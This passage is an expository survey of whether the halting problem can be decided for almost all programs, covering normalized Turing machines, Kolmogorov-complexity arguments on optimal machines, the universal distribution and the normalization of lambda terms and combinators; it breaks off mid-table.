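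Semigroups need not have inverses, which makes a short construction possible. We can take a semigroup with an undecidable word problem, add a new letter $x$, and add the relation $xa = x$ for every letter $a$, including $x$ itself. Everything after the first $x$ in a word is then irrelevant, so for words $u$ and $v$ in the old letters, a word beginning with $ux$ equals a word beginning with $vx$ exactly when $u$ equals $v$ in the old semigroup. For given $u$ and $v$, such pairs keep a fixed share of all pairs of words as the length grows, so any partial decider that answered on a generic set would solve the original word problem. This construction fails in a group, where $xa = x$ implies that $a$ is the identity, so the new relations would make the group trivial. This may help explain why the corresponding question about finitely presented groups has proved so much harder.

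The strongest grade is *absolutely undecidable*. *From biimmunity to absolute undecidability* applies the term to a problem if no algorithm that is right whenever it answers can answer on a non-negligible set, meaning one of positive upper density. The upper density is the largest value that the set's share of inputs keeps returning to or approaching as the size grows, so it exists even when the share has no limit. Myasnikov and Rybalov constructed such problems. Tossing a coin for each whole number to decide whether it belongs to a set also produces an example, with probability one. Any given algorithm that answers on infinitely many numbers matches all the tosses with probability zero, and there are only countably many algorithms, so with probability one every algorithm that is never wrong answers only finitely often. Halting for ordinary Turing machines is not absolutely undecidable, since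 at least 13.5% of programs contain no instruction that leads to the halt state.

Cloning works only against partial deciders. If an algorithm always answers but is sometimes wrong, the first answer in the parallel search may be wrong. In the earlier example with the classes $R_k$, the copies of each question fill a whole class of positive density, yet the problem is coarsely decidable.

### Normalized machines

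Clones of a Turing machine become rare as programs grow because each instruction can lead to more states. In a clone of $M$, all $2k$ copied instructions must lead back to the same $k$ states or to the halt state, while a random instruction can lead to any of $n + 1$ states. If every state of $M$ can be reached from the first, including clones with renamed states multiplies the number of clones by about $n^{k-1}$, but their share still goes to zero, now like $n^{-(k+1)}$.

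In 2017 Rybalov removed this effect by counting only *normalized* Turing machines, in which instructions near the beginning of the program may not lead to states with large numbers. For every Turing machine, there is a normalized one that computes the same function. Rybalov proved that no partial decider for halting answers on a generic set of normalized machines, whether the tape is one-way or two-way.

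A simple rule of this type shows how clones can keep a fixed share. Under this rule, the instructions of state $i$ can lead only to the halt state or to states numbered at most $2i + 1$. We can put any machine into this form by renumbering its states. We number the start state 1, number the new states that its instructions lead to, do the same for state 2, and so on, leaving out any state that never gets a number. Each state introduces at most two new ones, so after state $i$ we have used no number above $2i + 1$.

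An instruction of state $i$ now has $4(2i+2) = 8(i+1)$ possibilities, provided that the program has at least $2i + 1$ states. For all $n \geq 2k+1$, the clones of a normalized machine $M$ with $k$ states therefore make up a share

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{(8(i+1))^2}$$

of the $n$-state programs, and this expression does not contain $n$. It equals 1/256 for a one-state machine and about $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ for a five-state machine. Without the restriction, the clones of a five-state machine are a share of about $10^{-66}$ of the programs with a million states, and the share keeps falling.

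The rest of the proof works as before and now applies to every generic set, because at some size the share of programs outside such a set must fall below the fixed share of the clones.

Rybalov's theorem implies that the procedure of Hamkins and Miasnikov no longer settles almost every program. Under the rule above, half of the programs on a one-way tape still fall off at the first step. The other half move right, and a quarter of those return to state 1, where the procedure stops without an answer. It therefore fails on an eighth of all programs after one step, however large the programs are. When any state may follow any other, it fails at this step on only one program in $2(n+1)$. These programs are easy to judge, because a machine that moves right on a blank tape and stays in state 1 will do so forever. Tests for this loop and many others can be added to the procedure, but by Rybalov's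 theorem they cannot bring the undecided share down to zero.

There is a good case for the restriction, because state names make no difference to what a machine does, and the unrestricted count includes huge numbers of programs that differ only in those names. But the restriction also gives a lot of weight to programs that use few of their states. Under the rule above, both instructions of state 1 lead to state 1 or to the halt state in a quarter of all programs, so a quarter of the programs with a million states use only one of them.

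The hard instances produced by cloning are such padded programs, so cloning does not show that a typical program that uses most of its table is hard to judge. The one-way theorem has a similar weakness, because almost every program in its setting uses only a tiny part of its table. In both cases, a program's size is a poor measure of the size of the computation it describes.

Valmari calls a programming language *frequent* if, for each program, the programs that compute the same function make up at least some fixed positive share of all programs at every large size. Normalized machines under the rule above have this property. Cloning then applies if an algorithm can also list enough of the equivalent programs, as it can here by filling in the unused rows. Valmari remarks that it is surprisingly hard to find out whether a real language such as C++ has even the weaker property that only requires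 the programs to halt on the same inputs.

### Equations and statements of arithmetic

Cloning also works outside computer programs. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that tells whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. Rybalov (2019), in *On generic undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem for polynomial trees*, considered systems of such equations with each polynomial written as a binary tree, which has variables or the number 1 at its leaves and addition, subtraction or multiplication at its branching points. He proved that no partial decider answers on a generic set of these systems. Equivalent instances can come from adding $(1 - 1) \times T$ to a polynomial, where $T$ is any tree, since this makes the written expression longer without affecting whether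 the equation has a solution.

Rybalov (2017), in *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, did the same for formal arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, if formal arithmetic is consistent, there is a statement that its axioms neither prove nor refute. Rybalov proved that every generic set of arithmetic statements contains such a statement, which strengthens his 2015 result for strongly generic sets. The statements that the axioms leave unsettled therefore do not form a negligible set. As with programs, this result depends on counting long statements that may be roundabout versions of short ones.

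*Generically undecidable and hard problems* (Rybalov, 2024) gives a more general form of the amplification method. It also presents a decidable problem that no algorithm solves in polynomial time on a generic set. Amplification probably cannot produce this problem, so the proof takes a different route. One difficulty is that amplification searches through all clones of an input, and this search can take as long as necessary in a proof of undecidability but must be short in a proof about polynomial time.

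### Renumbering the instances

Restricting the order of the states can reverse the answer, and Astor shows that very few statements about "almost all programs" remain true when the numbering changes. Suppose we number all programs by whole numbers, giving the perfect squares to programs that have an instruction leading to the halt state and all other numbers to programs that have none. An algorithm can carry out this numbering. Only 1,000 of the first million programs could then halt, and a trivial check of the instruction table settles the other 99.9%. The share settled this way approaches one as the numbers grow, whatever kind of tape the machines use.

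Astor's remedy is *intrinsic density*, which a set has if its density is the same under every renumbering that an algorithm can carry out. A set of exceptions then counts as negligible only if it has density zero under every such renumbering. The programs that Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure leaves undecided are not negligible in this sense, because an algorithm can list them, so another numbering can give them density one. Astor proves that under this standard neither halting nor any other nontrivial property of the computed function is decidable almost everywhere.

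Intrinsic density restores the independence from numbering that computability theorists expect, but under it even the powers of two don't count as negligible among the whole numbers, because an algorithm can renumber the whole numbers so that powers of two become common. Intrinsic density therefore reflects the information in a problem more than how often a user will meet a hard instance. Estimating that frequency requires a particular reference distribution and a reason to think it resembles the user's programs.

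### The two-way tape

Neither of the main arguments works for ordinary Turing machines on a two-way tape when every program of the same size has equal weight. The proof of Hamkins and Miasnikov fails because the tape has no edge, so a typical run doesn't end early. Rybalov's proof for normalized machines fails because the share of clones goes to zero when the states are unrestricted. Cloning does show that halting is strongly undecidable in this model. It is not known whether halting is also super-undecidable, or whether some partial decider answers on a generic set.

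An easy refinement of the trivial test that settles 13.5% of large programs, not taken from the literature, is to ignore halt instructions in states that the machine can never reach. Draw an arrow from each state to the states that its two instructions lead to. If no path of arrows runs from the start state to the halt state, the program never halts. Let $r$ be the share of states that the paths from the start state reach. These states have about $2rn$ instructions between them, and all of the instructions miss any given state with probability about $e^{-2r}$. The share of states not reached is therefore

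$$1 - r = e^{-2r},$$

which gives $r \approx 0.797$. The halt state is as likely to be missed as any other, so the refined test settles about 20.3% of large programs. That is half as many again as before, but far from the majority that Hamkins and Miasnikov asked about.

Simulation is harder to use here than on a one-way tape. Each instruction leads to the halt state with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a run has no substantial chance of halting until it has used on the order of $n$ different instructions. The random-walk argument covers only about the first $\sqrt{n}$ steps, before a state repeats. After that, the machine may still reach unused instructions by reading a different symbol in a state it has already visited, and its moves depend on what it wrote earlier.

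A positive answer could come from a proof that almost all runs either halt or enter a loop that an algorithm can recognise. A negative answer would follow if every machine $M$ had a family of programs that an algorithm can list, that halt exactly when $M$ does, and that keep a fixed share of all programs at large sizes. Copying the table of $M$ into a larger one is too restrictive for this, since the copy has to reproduce every instruction. As of December 2026, no solution appears to have been published since Bienvenu and colleagues listed the question as open.

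## Programs as bit strings: every algorithm fails on a positive share

For Turing machines, whether an algorithm can decide halting for most programs has depended on the tape, the order of the states and how much of its table a typical program uses. Bienvenu and colleagues avoid these details by treating a program as a string of bits and requiring only that the programming language doesn't waste bits. In every such language, each algorithm fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as programs get longer.

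### Languages that don't waste bits

A *machine* in this setting is a computable rule $U$ that turns a program $p$, which is a string of bits, into an output $U(p)$, which is another string. Programs have no separate input, and $p$ has no output if it never halts. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ under $U$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$C_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

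A machine $U$ is *optimal* if for every machine $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that $C_U(x) \leq C_V(x) + c$ for all $x$. The shortest program for $x$ on $U$ is then at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest one on $V$, however long $x$ is.

We can build an optimal machine $U$ by numbering all machines and letting $U$ read a program in two parts. The first part is the number of a machine, which acts like an interpreter for the second part, a program for that machine. To mark where the number ends, we write each of its bits twice and then add 01. If $V$ has a ten-bit number, $U$ needs at most 22 bits more than $V$ for any output.

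This condition excludes the rigged languages. Adding the spaces that SpaciousC++ requires doubles the length of a C++ program, so the difference in length has no constant limit. In *Universality and Almost Decidability*, Calude and Desfontaines (2015) describe a similar language with numbered programs, where the meaningful programs are at the perfect squares and all the others halt at once. Squaring a number roughly doubles how many binary digits it has, so this language isn't optimal either.

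State tables waste bits too, because many of them differ only in the names of their states. A table with 1,000 states takes about 23,900 bits to write down. If the machine can reach all of its states, about 8,500 of those bits record only the choice of names, and the number of wasted bits grows with the number of states.

Some of the results need a stronger condition, that the machine $U$ is *effectively optimal*. This means that every other machine has a compiler into $U$, an algorithm that always finishes and turns each program into one that behaves identically and is at most a constant longer. The machine built above is effectively optimal, since its compilers only add a prefix. A *left-total* machine, on which the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order, can be optimal but never effectively optimal. We can make one from any optimal machine by giving each $n$-bit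 program the first free $n$-bit string when it halts. But a compiler must always finish, so it would have to find a program's new string without waiting for the program to halt.

### The theorem and its proof

Fix an optimal machine, and consider all strings of at most $n$ bits. An algorithm fails on a program if it gives the wrong answer or none. Bienvenu and colleagues prove four statements:

1. For every algorithm, there is a positive number that its failure share exceeds at all large enough $n$.
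2. There is one positive number that the failure share of every algorithm exceeds at infinitely many $n$.
3. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some algorithm that is allowed to err has a failure share below $\varepsilon$ at infinitely many $n$.
4. For algorithms that never err, the third statement is true on some optimal machines and false on others. It is true on left-total machines and false on all effectively optimal ones.

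The first statement implies that halting is neither generically nor coarsely decidable on any optimal machine. This also settles whether halting can fail to be decidable on a generic set for a language of this kind, which Calude and Desfontaines had left open.

The proof of the first statement uses the number $H_n$ of halting programs with at most $n$ bits. The first half of the proof shows that $H_n$ takes about $n$ bits to describe.

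1. Anyone who knows $n$ and $H_n$ can run all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $H_n$ of them have halted. The others never will.
2. The first string that is not among the outputs has no program of $n$ bits or fewer, so its complexity is above $n$.
3. Suppose $H_n$ had a description $d$ bits shorter than $n$. That description, together with a note of the number $d$, would determine $n$ and $H_n$ and therefore the string in step 2. The note takes only about $2\log_2 d$ bits, so for large $d$ the string would have a program shorter than $n$ bits, which is impossible.

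Describing $H_n$ therefore takes at least $n - c$ bits for some constant $c$, and a similar argument shows that this holds even when $n$ is known. The second half of the proof shows that a good decider would give a shorter description.

4. Suppose an algorithm $A$ fails on at most $2^{n-d}$ programs of at most $n$ bits. We run it on all of them in parallel until no more than $2^{n-d}$ are without an answer, and count the "yes" answers.
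5. The missing and wrong answers can put this count off by at most $2 \cdot 2^{n-d}$. A correction of about $n - d$ bits therefore gives $H_n$ exactly.
6. With the note of $d$, this describes $H_n$ in $n - d + 2\log_2 d + c'$ bits, where $c'$ includes the length of $A$. Since $H_n$ needs $n - c$ bits, $d - 2\log_2 d$ is at most $c + c'$.

So $d$ can't exceed some fixed value, and the share of failures can't fall below a fixed positive number.

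This proof doesn't use clones, unlike the arguments about normalized Turing machines. Bienvenu and colleagues construct an optimal machine on which no two halting programs of the same length have the same output, and the theorem applies to it too. The objection that the hard instances are short programs with padding is therefore weaker here. However, the proof doesn't identify any specific program on which the decider fails.

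### What the other three statements add

The bound in the first statement gets weaker as the algorithm gets longer, because $c'$ includes the algorithm's text. For the second statement, Bienvenu and colleagues choose sizes $n$ whose binary digits begin with the text of $A$. The text then doesn't have to be counted separately, because $A$ can be read from $n$. Every algorithm has infinitely many such sizes, but for an algorithm of 1,000 bits they start at around $2^{1000}$. At any size we could use, the theorem therefore does not rule out a long algorithm that very rarely fails.

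The algorithm behind the third statement uses a fraction $r$ slightly below $\bar\rho$, the upper density of the halting programs. At infinitely many sizes, more than a share $r$ of the programs halt, and the algorithm can find such sizes by running programs. At each of these sizes, it waits until a share $r$ has halted, then answers "yes" for those programs and "no" for the rest. It errs only on the halting programs it missed, whose share is at most about $\bar\rho - r$. A suitable $r$ exists, but we have no way to find out which fractions qualify.

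An algorithm that must never give a wrong answer can't guess "no" in this way, but on a left-total machine it doesn't need to. Given a lower and an upper bound on the share of $n$-bit programs that halt, it can answer "yes" for programs at the start of the alphabetical order and "no" for those at the end, and give no answer for the small group in between.

For effectively optimal machines, the proof uses an argument by Nancy Lynch. A string is highly compressible if its complexity is less than half its length. Fewer than $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ are highly compressible. Suppose an algorithm could correctly identify infinitely many strings that are not highly compressible. Then the phrase "the first string longer than $2N$ bits that the algorithm identifies" would describe, in roughly $\log_2 N$ bits, a string whose complexity is at least $N$, which is a contradiction for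 large $N$. An algorithm that is never wrong about compressibility can therefore answer "no" only finitely often, and "yes" only on a negligible set. A compiler turns each string $x$ into a program that is at most a constant number of bits longer and halts exactly when $x$ is highly compressible. These programs make up a fixed share of all programs, and an error-free algorithm can decide halting for only a vanishing fraction of them.

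Lynch published results of this kind in 1974. As Valmari recounts, she showed that without a condition like optimality, the hard share approaches one for every tester under one numbering of programs, while under another, some tester's hard share approaches zero. In 1999 Christian Schindelhauer and Andreas Jakoby sketched a proof that the error share of an algorithm that always answers does not approach zero. Sven Köhler, Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler added in 2005 that one positive lower bound on the error share applies to all such algorithms at infinitely many sizes. Their results were for frequent languages, in which the programs equivalent to any given one keep a fixed share, and needed a technical condition on how a program and its input are combined into one string. Optimality makes these conditions unnecessary.

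### How small a positive share can be

The theorem doesn't establish how large the failure share is, and on some optimal machines it is tiny. Any optimal machine can be changed so that it runs a program only if 20 extra zeros follow it, and loops forever on every other string. The new machine is still optimal, because each output needs only 20 more bits. But an algorithm that always answers "no" is now wrong on fewer than one string in a million, because only strings ending in 20 zeros can halt.

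Valmari's result for C++ gives an idea of the numbers that such proofs produce. He considers pairs of a C++ program without comments and an input file, and measures their size in bytes. The input file can hold any bytes at all, so it provides the dense storage that C++ source code may lack. For every tester that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is never wrong, he proves that at infinitely many sizes the share of undecided pairs that halt is at least

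$$\frac{1}{2 \cdot 256^{|P|+1}},$$

where $|P|$ is the length in bytes of a program that can run any other C++ program. If $P$ had only 1,000 bytes, this would be about $10^{-2411}$. The true share may be far larger, but the proof gives no reason to expect a user to meet such a pair.

The result also depends on whether a program can use all of its bits. Valmari considers files that consist of a program followed by arbitrary text. If the program can read the text as data, it can interpret programs written in any other language, so the language doesn't waste bits and the positive bound applies. If it can't, the text is dead code, and most long files consist of a short program and a lot of dead code. For most files, a tester with a table of answers for all short programs can then decide whether the program halts on an empty input. With a large enough table, the tester's failure share stays below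 any chosen positive number at every size.

### Random choices and the share that halts

Random choices don't help an algorithm avoid these failures. Bienvenu and colleagues measure the failure rate of a randomised algorithm as an average over both programs and coin tosses, and prove that the first two statements still hold. The same counting argument works if we add up the probabilities of "yes" instead of counting the "yes" answers.

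An algorithm that tosses its coins once and uses the same results for every program is a partial exception. With positive probability, it can answer for every program with an error share that comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sizes, which no deterministic algorithm can do. It uses the tosses to guess sizes and waiting times. The good sizes vary with the tosses, so at any given size the failure rate averaged over the tosses still stays above a positive bound. The exception disappears if the answers must contain no errors.

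The same counting argument shows that, on an optimal machine, the share of programs that halt does not approach a limit as program size grows. A prediction within $2^{-d}$ of the true share leaves only about $n - d$ bits of $H_n$ to fill in, which is too few if $d$ is large. Every computable sequence of predictions therefore stays at least a fixed distance from the true share at all large sizes. If the share approached a limit, an algorithm that tried every fraction again and again would come arbitrarily close to the share infinitely often, which contradicts this bound.

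### Testers that stay silent, loop or err

Valmari divides partial deciders into three-way testers, which always stop but may output "I don't know", and generic-case testers, which may run forever instead. He compares both with approximating testers, which always answer "yes" or "no" but may be wrong. He asks which of a tester's failures occur on halting programs and which occur on non-halting ones.

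His proof adapts the diagonal argument to frequent languages and to the question of whether a program halts when given its own text. For a three-way tester $T$, let $P$ be a program that runs $T$ on its input and does the opposite of a "yes" or "no" answer. $P$ also halts if $T$ outputs "I don't know". Let $Q$ be any program that halts on the same inputs as $P$. If $T$ output "yes" for $Q$, then $P$ would loop on $Q$, so $Q$ would loop on its own text and the answer would be wrong. A "no" would be wrong for the same reason. $T$ must therefore output "I don't know", and $Q$ halts on its own text. In a frequent language, such programs make up a fixed share of all programs. If we change $P$ to loop on "I don't know", the same argument gives a fixed share of undecided programs that never halt on their own text.

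| Tester | On a hard instance | Hard instances it can't avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way | Outputs "I don't know" | A positive share that halt and a positive share that don't |
| Generic-case | Runs forever | A positive share that don't halt |
| Approximating | Gives a wrong answer | A positive share in total |

A generic-case tester can avoid failing on halting programs by running the program alongside its analysis and answering "yes" if the program stops. A three-way tester can't do this, because it would have to decide when to give up. An approximating tester can avoid errors on halting programs by always answering "yes", or on non-halting programs by always answering "no", but it can't avoid both kinds of error.

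### Programs that stop late

A well-known paper, *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008), seems to contradict all this. It gives a computable waiting time after which a program that is still running has a probability of less than $2^{-k}$ of ever halting. An algorithm could apparently run each program for that long, answer "no" if it hadn't stopped, and almost always be right.

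The probability in question depends on a distribution over running times, which Calude and Stay postulate. Let $t_i$ be the number of steps that the $i$-th program takes to halt. They give time $i$ the probability

$$\rho(i) = \frac{2^{-i}}{t_i\,\Upsilon}, \qquad \Upsilon = \sum_{i \geq 1} \frac{2^{-i}}{t_i},$$

where the terms for programs that never halt are zero. The sum $\Upsilon$ is computable, because a program that has run for a long time can add only a little to it. Their theorem states that if a program hasn't stopped by a time $T > k - \lfloor \log_2 \Upsilon \rfloor$, the probability that it eventually halts is below $2^{-k}$.

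This waiting time doesn't depend on the program or its length. If the first program in the list halts after one step, $\Upsilon$ is at least one half, and waiting 22 steps is enough to reduce the probability of a later halt to one in a million. A program that needs 23 steps to copy its input to its output would therefore count as one that almost certainly never halts. The proof uses only the bound of $2^{-k}$ on the total probability of the times from $T$ on. It shows that the postulated distribution rarely produces a long time, but doesn't show how many programs run for a long time.

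If we count programs instead, the conclusion is the opposite. For any computable waiting time $t(n)$, an algorithm can run each program of $n$ bits for $t(n)$ steps and answer "no" if it is still running. This algorithm errs only on programs that halt later. By the first statement of Bienvenu and colleagues' theorem, these programs keep a positive share, however long the waiting time is.

Bienvenu and colleagues also calculate how long one would have to wait. Let $BB(k)$ be the longest running time of any halting program with at most $k$ bits. This function grows faster than every computable function. If at most $2^{n-k}$ of the halting programs of at most $n$ bits are still running after $t$ steps, then $t$ is at least $BB(k')$, where $k'$ is smaller than $k$ by only about $2\log_2 k$ plus a constant. Calude and Stay's waiting time grows by one step each time $k$ grows by one.

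Calude and Stay also argue that long stopping times are rare. If a program of $N$ bits halts at time $t$, then "the number of steps this program takes" describes $t$ in about $N$ bits. Most large numbers have no such short description, which rules out most later times as stopping times for the program. This is true, but it also follows from the fact that programs of $N$ bits have at most $2^N$ stopping times, since any finite set of times is sparse among the whole numbers. Every one of those programs could still halt at one of the rare times.

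They acknowledge that the choice of distribution is "paramount" and that the choice of machine also matters. On one machine they cite, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long. Their second argument then applies only after more than $2^{6968}$ steps, and they call running such computations hopeless.

Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, instead put a distribution on the halting programs. Program number $x$ gets a weight proportional to $2^{-x}$ divided by its running time. Their algorithm computes a time threshold, runs the program until then, and classifies it as non-halting if it is still running, with a stated probability of error. That probability is correct for this distribution. But if the first program halts after one step, all programs numbered above 31 together have less than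 one billionth of the total weight, so a table of answers for the first 31 programs would work as well.

### Giving simple inputs more weight

Other distributions make problems harder. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, give each string $x$ the weight

$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)},$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity for languages in which no program is the beginning of another. This restriction keeps the total weight at or below one. A string of a million zeros has a program of perhaps a few dozen bits, while a typical string of a million bits has none much shorter than itself, so the string of zeros gets vastly more weight. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this *universal distribution* as a rigorous form of Occam's razor. Its main property, which Leonid Levin proved, is that it dominates every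 distribution $P$ that an algorithm can approximate from below: for some constant $c$, $P(x) \leq c \cdot m(x)$ for all $x$.

Li and Vitányi's theorem is about any algorithm that halts on every input. Let $t(x)$ be its running time on $x$, and let $T(n)$ be the longest running time on inputs of length $n$. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$,

$$\frac{\sum_{|x|=n} m(x)\,t(x)}{\sum_{|x|=n} m(x)} \geq \frac{T(n)}{c}.$$

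The average running time can't exceed the longest, so under this distribution the two grow at the same rate.

The worst input has a short description. We can find it by running the algorithm on all inputs of length $n$ and taking the slowest, or the first of these if several tie. This procedure needs only $n$ and the algorithm's text, so the worst input is nearly as simple as $n$ itself. It therefore receives at least a fixed share $1/c$ of the total weight at length $n$ and contributes at least $T(n)/c$ to the average.

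Quicksort, a common sorting method, illustrates this. Its basic version takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps for a list of $n$ items in random order, but $n^2$ steps if the list is already sorted. Sorted lists are simple, so the average number of steps under the universal distribution is also of order $n^2$. Users do sort lists that are already nearly in order, and Li and Vitányi note that programmers often choose other methods for this reason.

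The constant $c$ can be enormous, since it grows exponentially with the length of the description that picks out the worst inputs. The algorithm must also halt on every input, because otherwise the search for the slowest input might never end, so the theorem doesn't apply to a partial decider that sometimes runs forever. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a version for fast algorithms that may err, in which an algorithm whose error probability at length $n$ is at most $1/n^3$ under this distribution errs on only finitely many inputs. In this version, the input with the short description is the first one the algorithm answers incorrectly. Finding that input requires a way to check the answers, so the problem must be decidable.

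For halting, a weaker conclusion follows directly from Levin's inequality. Let $P$ spread the weight that $m$ gives to each length evenly over the strings of that length. An algorithm can approximate $P$ from below, so $m$ is at least $P/c$ for some constant $c$. For any set of $n$-bit strings, its share under $m$ is therefore at least $1/c$ times its share under equal weights. Every algorithm for halting on an optimal machine fails on a positive share of programs under equal weights, so it also fails on a positive share at infinitely many lengths under $m$, which gives simple programs more weight.

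Li and Vitányi argue that real inputs come from computable processes, so the universal distribution $m$ is a better guide to practice than equal weights. A method that does well under $m$ does well under every distribution that $m$ dominates, up to a constant. But a method that does badly under $m$ may still do well on the inputs its users have, as quicksort does on randomly ordered lists. Nobody can sample from $m$ either, because $K$ is not computable.

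Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, replace $K$ with a version that counts only programs that run within a time limit. Under a hardness assumption, the resulting distribution can be sampled efficiently and dominates every other efficiently sampled distribution. They use it to characterise the decidable problems that are easy on average under all such distributions. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the criterion and a later version that needs no unproved assumption. A problem qualifies if the time to solve an input $x$ is at most exponential in the gap between its time-limited complexity and $K(x)$, plus a term for its length. The gap is large only if $x$ has a short program that takes very long to produce it, so such a problem can be hard only on inputs that an efficient process would rarely generate. Goldberg,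 Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that it is still open whether such a problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large class that includes NP, can be hard on any inputs at all.

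## Lambda terms and combinators: opposite answers from different size measures

Changing a Turing machine's tape changes what its programs do, so a change in the share that halt is unsurprising. In the lambda calculus, switching from one measure of program length to another can take the share from almost all to almost none, even though every program behaves exactly as before. Renumbering programs can have the same effect, but only with artificial numberings, whereas researchers use both length measures for other purposes.

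### Programs made of functions

Alonzo Church proposed the lambda calculus in the 1930s, and functional programming languages such as Haskell grew out of it. A program, or *term*, is a variable such as $x$, a function $\lambda x.t$ that takes an argument $x$ and returns $t$, or an application $t\,u$ of one term to another. To run a term, we pick a part of the form $(\lambda x.t)\,u$ and replace it with $t$, substituting $u$ for $x$. The run ends when no such part is left. A term is *closed* if each of its variables belongs to a lambda around it.

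The term $(\lambda x.x)(\lambda y.y)$ becomes $\lambda y.y$ after one step, and the run stops. The function $\lambda x.xx$ applies its argument to itself. In the term $\Omega = (\lambda x.xx)(\lambda x.xx)$, that argument is another copy of the function, so each step produces $\Omega$ again and the run never ends.

Many terms have more than one part that can be replaced, and the choice can determine whether the run ends. In $(\lambda x.\lambda y.y)\,\Omega$, the function ignores its argument. If we replace the whole term first, the run ends after one step, but if we keep working on $\Omega$, the run never ends. A term is *strongly normalizing* if every order of steps ends, and *weakly normalizing* if at least one does. No algorithm decides either property for all terms.

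### When variables cost nothing, almost every term ends

In *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (2013), David, Grygiel and colleagues define the size of a term as its number of lambdas plus its number of applications, so variables have size zero. They count terms that differ only in the names of their variables as one. They prove that the fraction of closed terms of a given size that are strongly normalizing tends to one as the size grows.

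The reason is that a variable may refer to any lambda above it, at no cost. Lambdas at the front of a term are available to all of its variables, so terms with many lambdas there are especially numerous. If a term of size $n$ begins with $p$ lambdas and has no others, it has $n-p$ applications and $n-p+1$ variables, each with $p$ lambdas to choose from. The number of such terms is

$$C(n-p)\;p^{\,n-p+1},$$

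where $C(m)$ is the Catalan number, which counts the ways to arrange $m$ applications. More lambdas mean more choices for each variable but fewer variables. For $n = 1{,}000$ the number is largest at $p = 137$. David and colleagues show that almost every term does begin with a long chain of lambdas, and that each lambda near the front belongs to many variables.

For the same reason, a fixed closed term, even one as simple as $\lambda x.x$, almost never occurs inside a large random one. A closed part can't use any of the lambdas above it. Suppose 100 lambdas stand above some point in a term. There is only one way to put $\Omega$, which has size 5, at that point, but there are $42 \times 100^6$, or 42 trillion, ways to fill it with a term of the same size made of five applications and variables that refer to those lambdas.

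A term without $\Omega$ can still loop in many other ways, so the proof uses the term's *width*. A lambda is *binding* if at least one variable refers to it. The width is the size of the largest set of binding lambdas in which none lies inside another. $\Omega$ has width two because neither of its two binding lambdas lies inside the other.

Every term of width one stops reducing after finitely many steps. If a step reduces $(\lambda x.t)\,u$ and $x$ occurs in $t$, then $\lambda x$ is a binding lambda, and $u$ can't contain another because the two would be side by side. The step may copy $u$ many times, but it removes one binding lambda and creates none. If $x$ doesn't occur in $t$, the step copies nothing and removes at least one lambda. A sequence of these two kinds of step must therefore end.

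David and colleagues show that almost all terms have width at most two by turning each wider term into a term of the same size whose first lambda binds exactly three variables. Different wider terms give different results, so there are at most as many wider terms as terms of this kind. Such terms are a negligible fraction of all terms. If the first $k$ lambdas together bind $m$ variables, there are nearly $k^m$ ways to divide the variables among those lambdas, and when $m$ is large, very few of these give the first lambda exactly three.

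Some terms of width two, such as $\Omega$, loop. In the smallest part that has width two, one term of width one is applied to another. David and colleagues call the whole term *safe* if, on at least one of the two sides, the path that always follows the function rather than the argument meets no binding lambda. Both sides of $\Omega$ begin with a binding lambda, so $\Omega$ isn't safe. All safe terms and all terms of width one are strongly normalizing, and the rest are a negligible fraction of all terms. A partial decider can therefore settle almost every term without running it, by answering "yes" if the term is safe or has width one and giving no answer otherwise.

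David and colleagues acknowledge that the result could count against their model, because programs that people write contain groups of three or more functions side by side and a random term of width two does not.

### Almost every combinator contains a loop

Combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel invented and Haskell Curry developed, does without variables. Its terms, called *combinators*, consist of the symbols $K$, $S$ and $I$ joined by application, with three rules:

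$$K\,u\,v \to u, \qquad S\,u\,v\,w \to u\,w\,(v\,w), \qquad I\,u \to u.$$

The combinator $SII$ applies its argument to itself, so $SII(SII)$ loops like $\Omega$. Combinators can express everything lambda terms can, and the standard translations between the two languages preserve strong normalization. Yet David and colleagues prove that almost no combinator is strongly normalizing when size is the number of applications.

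Combinators have no variables that can refer to distant lambdas, and each place in a large random combinator has a fixed chance of holding any given small combinator. Any given combinator therefore occurs in almost all large ones. In particular, almost all large combinators contain $SII(SII)$, which can be reduced forever, so they have at least one order of steps that never ends.

The formulas in the proof also show how large a combinator must be for this to happen. The share without $SII(SII)$ shrinks by a factor of about $1 - 1.34 \times 10^{-6}$ with each added application. It is 87% at 100,000 applications, 26% at a million, and below 0.0002% at ten million. The share of strongly normalizing combinators is even smaller, because some combinators without $SII(SII)$ also loop.

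The two theorems don't conflict, because translating between the two systems changes the size of terms. Translating combinators into lambda terms multiplies size by at most a constant, but the resulting terms form a negligible set of lambda terms. The standard translation from lambda terms to combinators can increase size exponentially, because it uses extra combinators to encode each link between a variable and its lambda.

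### Charging for distance within the lambda calculus

*A natural counting of lambda terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2015) obtains the same result for the lambda calculus as for combinators, so the opposite answers do not require different languages. The paper uses Nicolaas de Bruijn's notation, which replaces each variable with an *index*, the number of lambdas between the variable and the lambda that binds it. The term $\lambda x.\lambda y.x$ becomes $\lambda\lambda 1$, since there is one lambda in between, and $\Omega$ becomes $(\lambda\,0\,0)(\lambda\,0\,0)$. Lambdas and applications still have size one, but an index $k$ has size $k + 1$.

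In the measure of David and colleagues, the two lambdas and three applications of $\Omega$ give it size 5. With indices, its four zeros add one each, for a size of 9. The difference can be much greater when variables are far from their lambdas:

| Term | Size if variables cost nothing | Size with de Bruijn indices |
|---|---|---|
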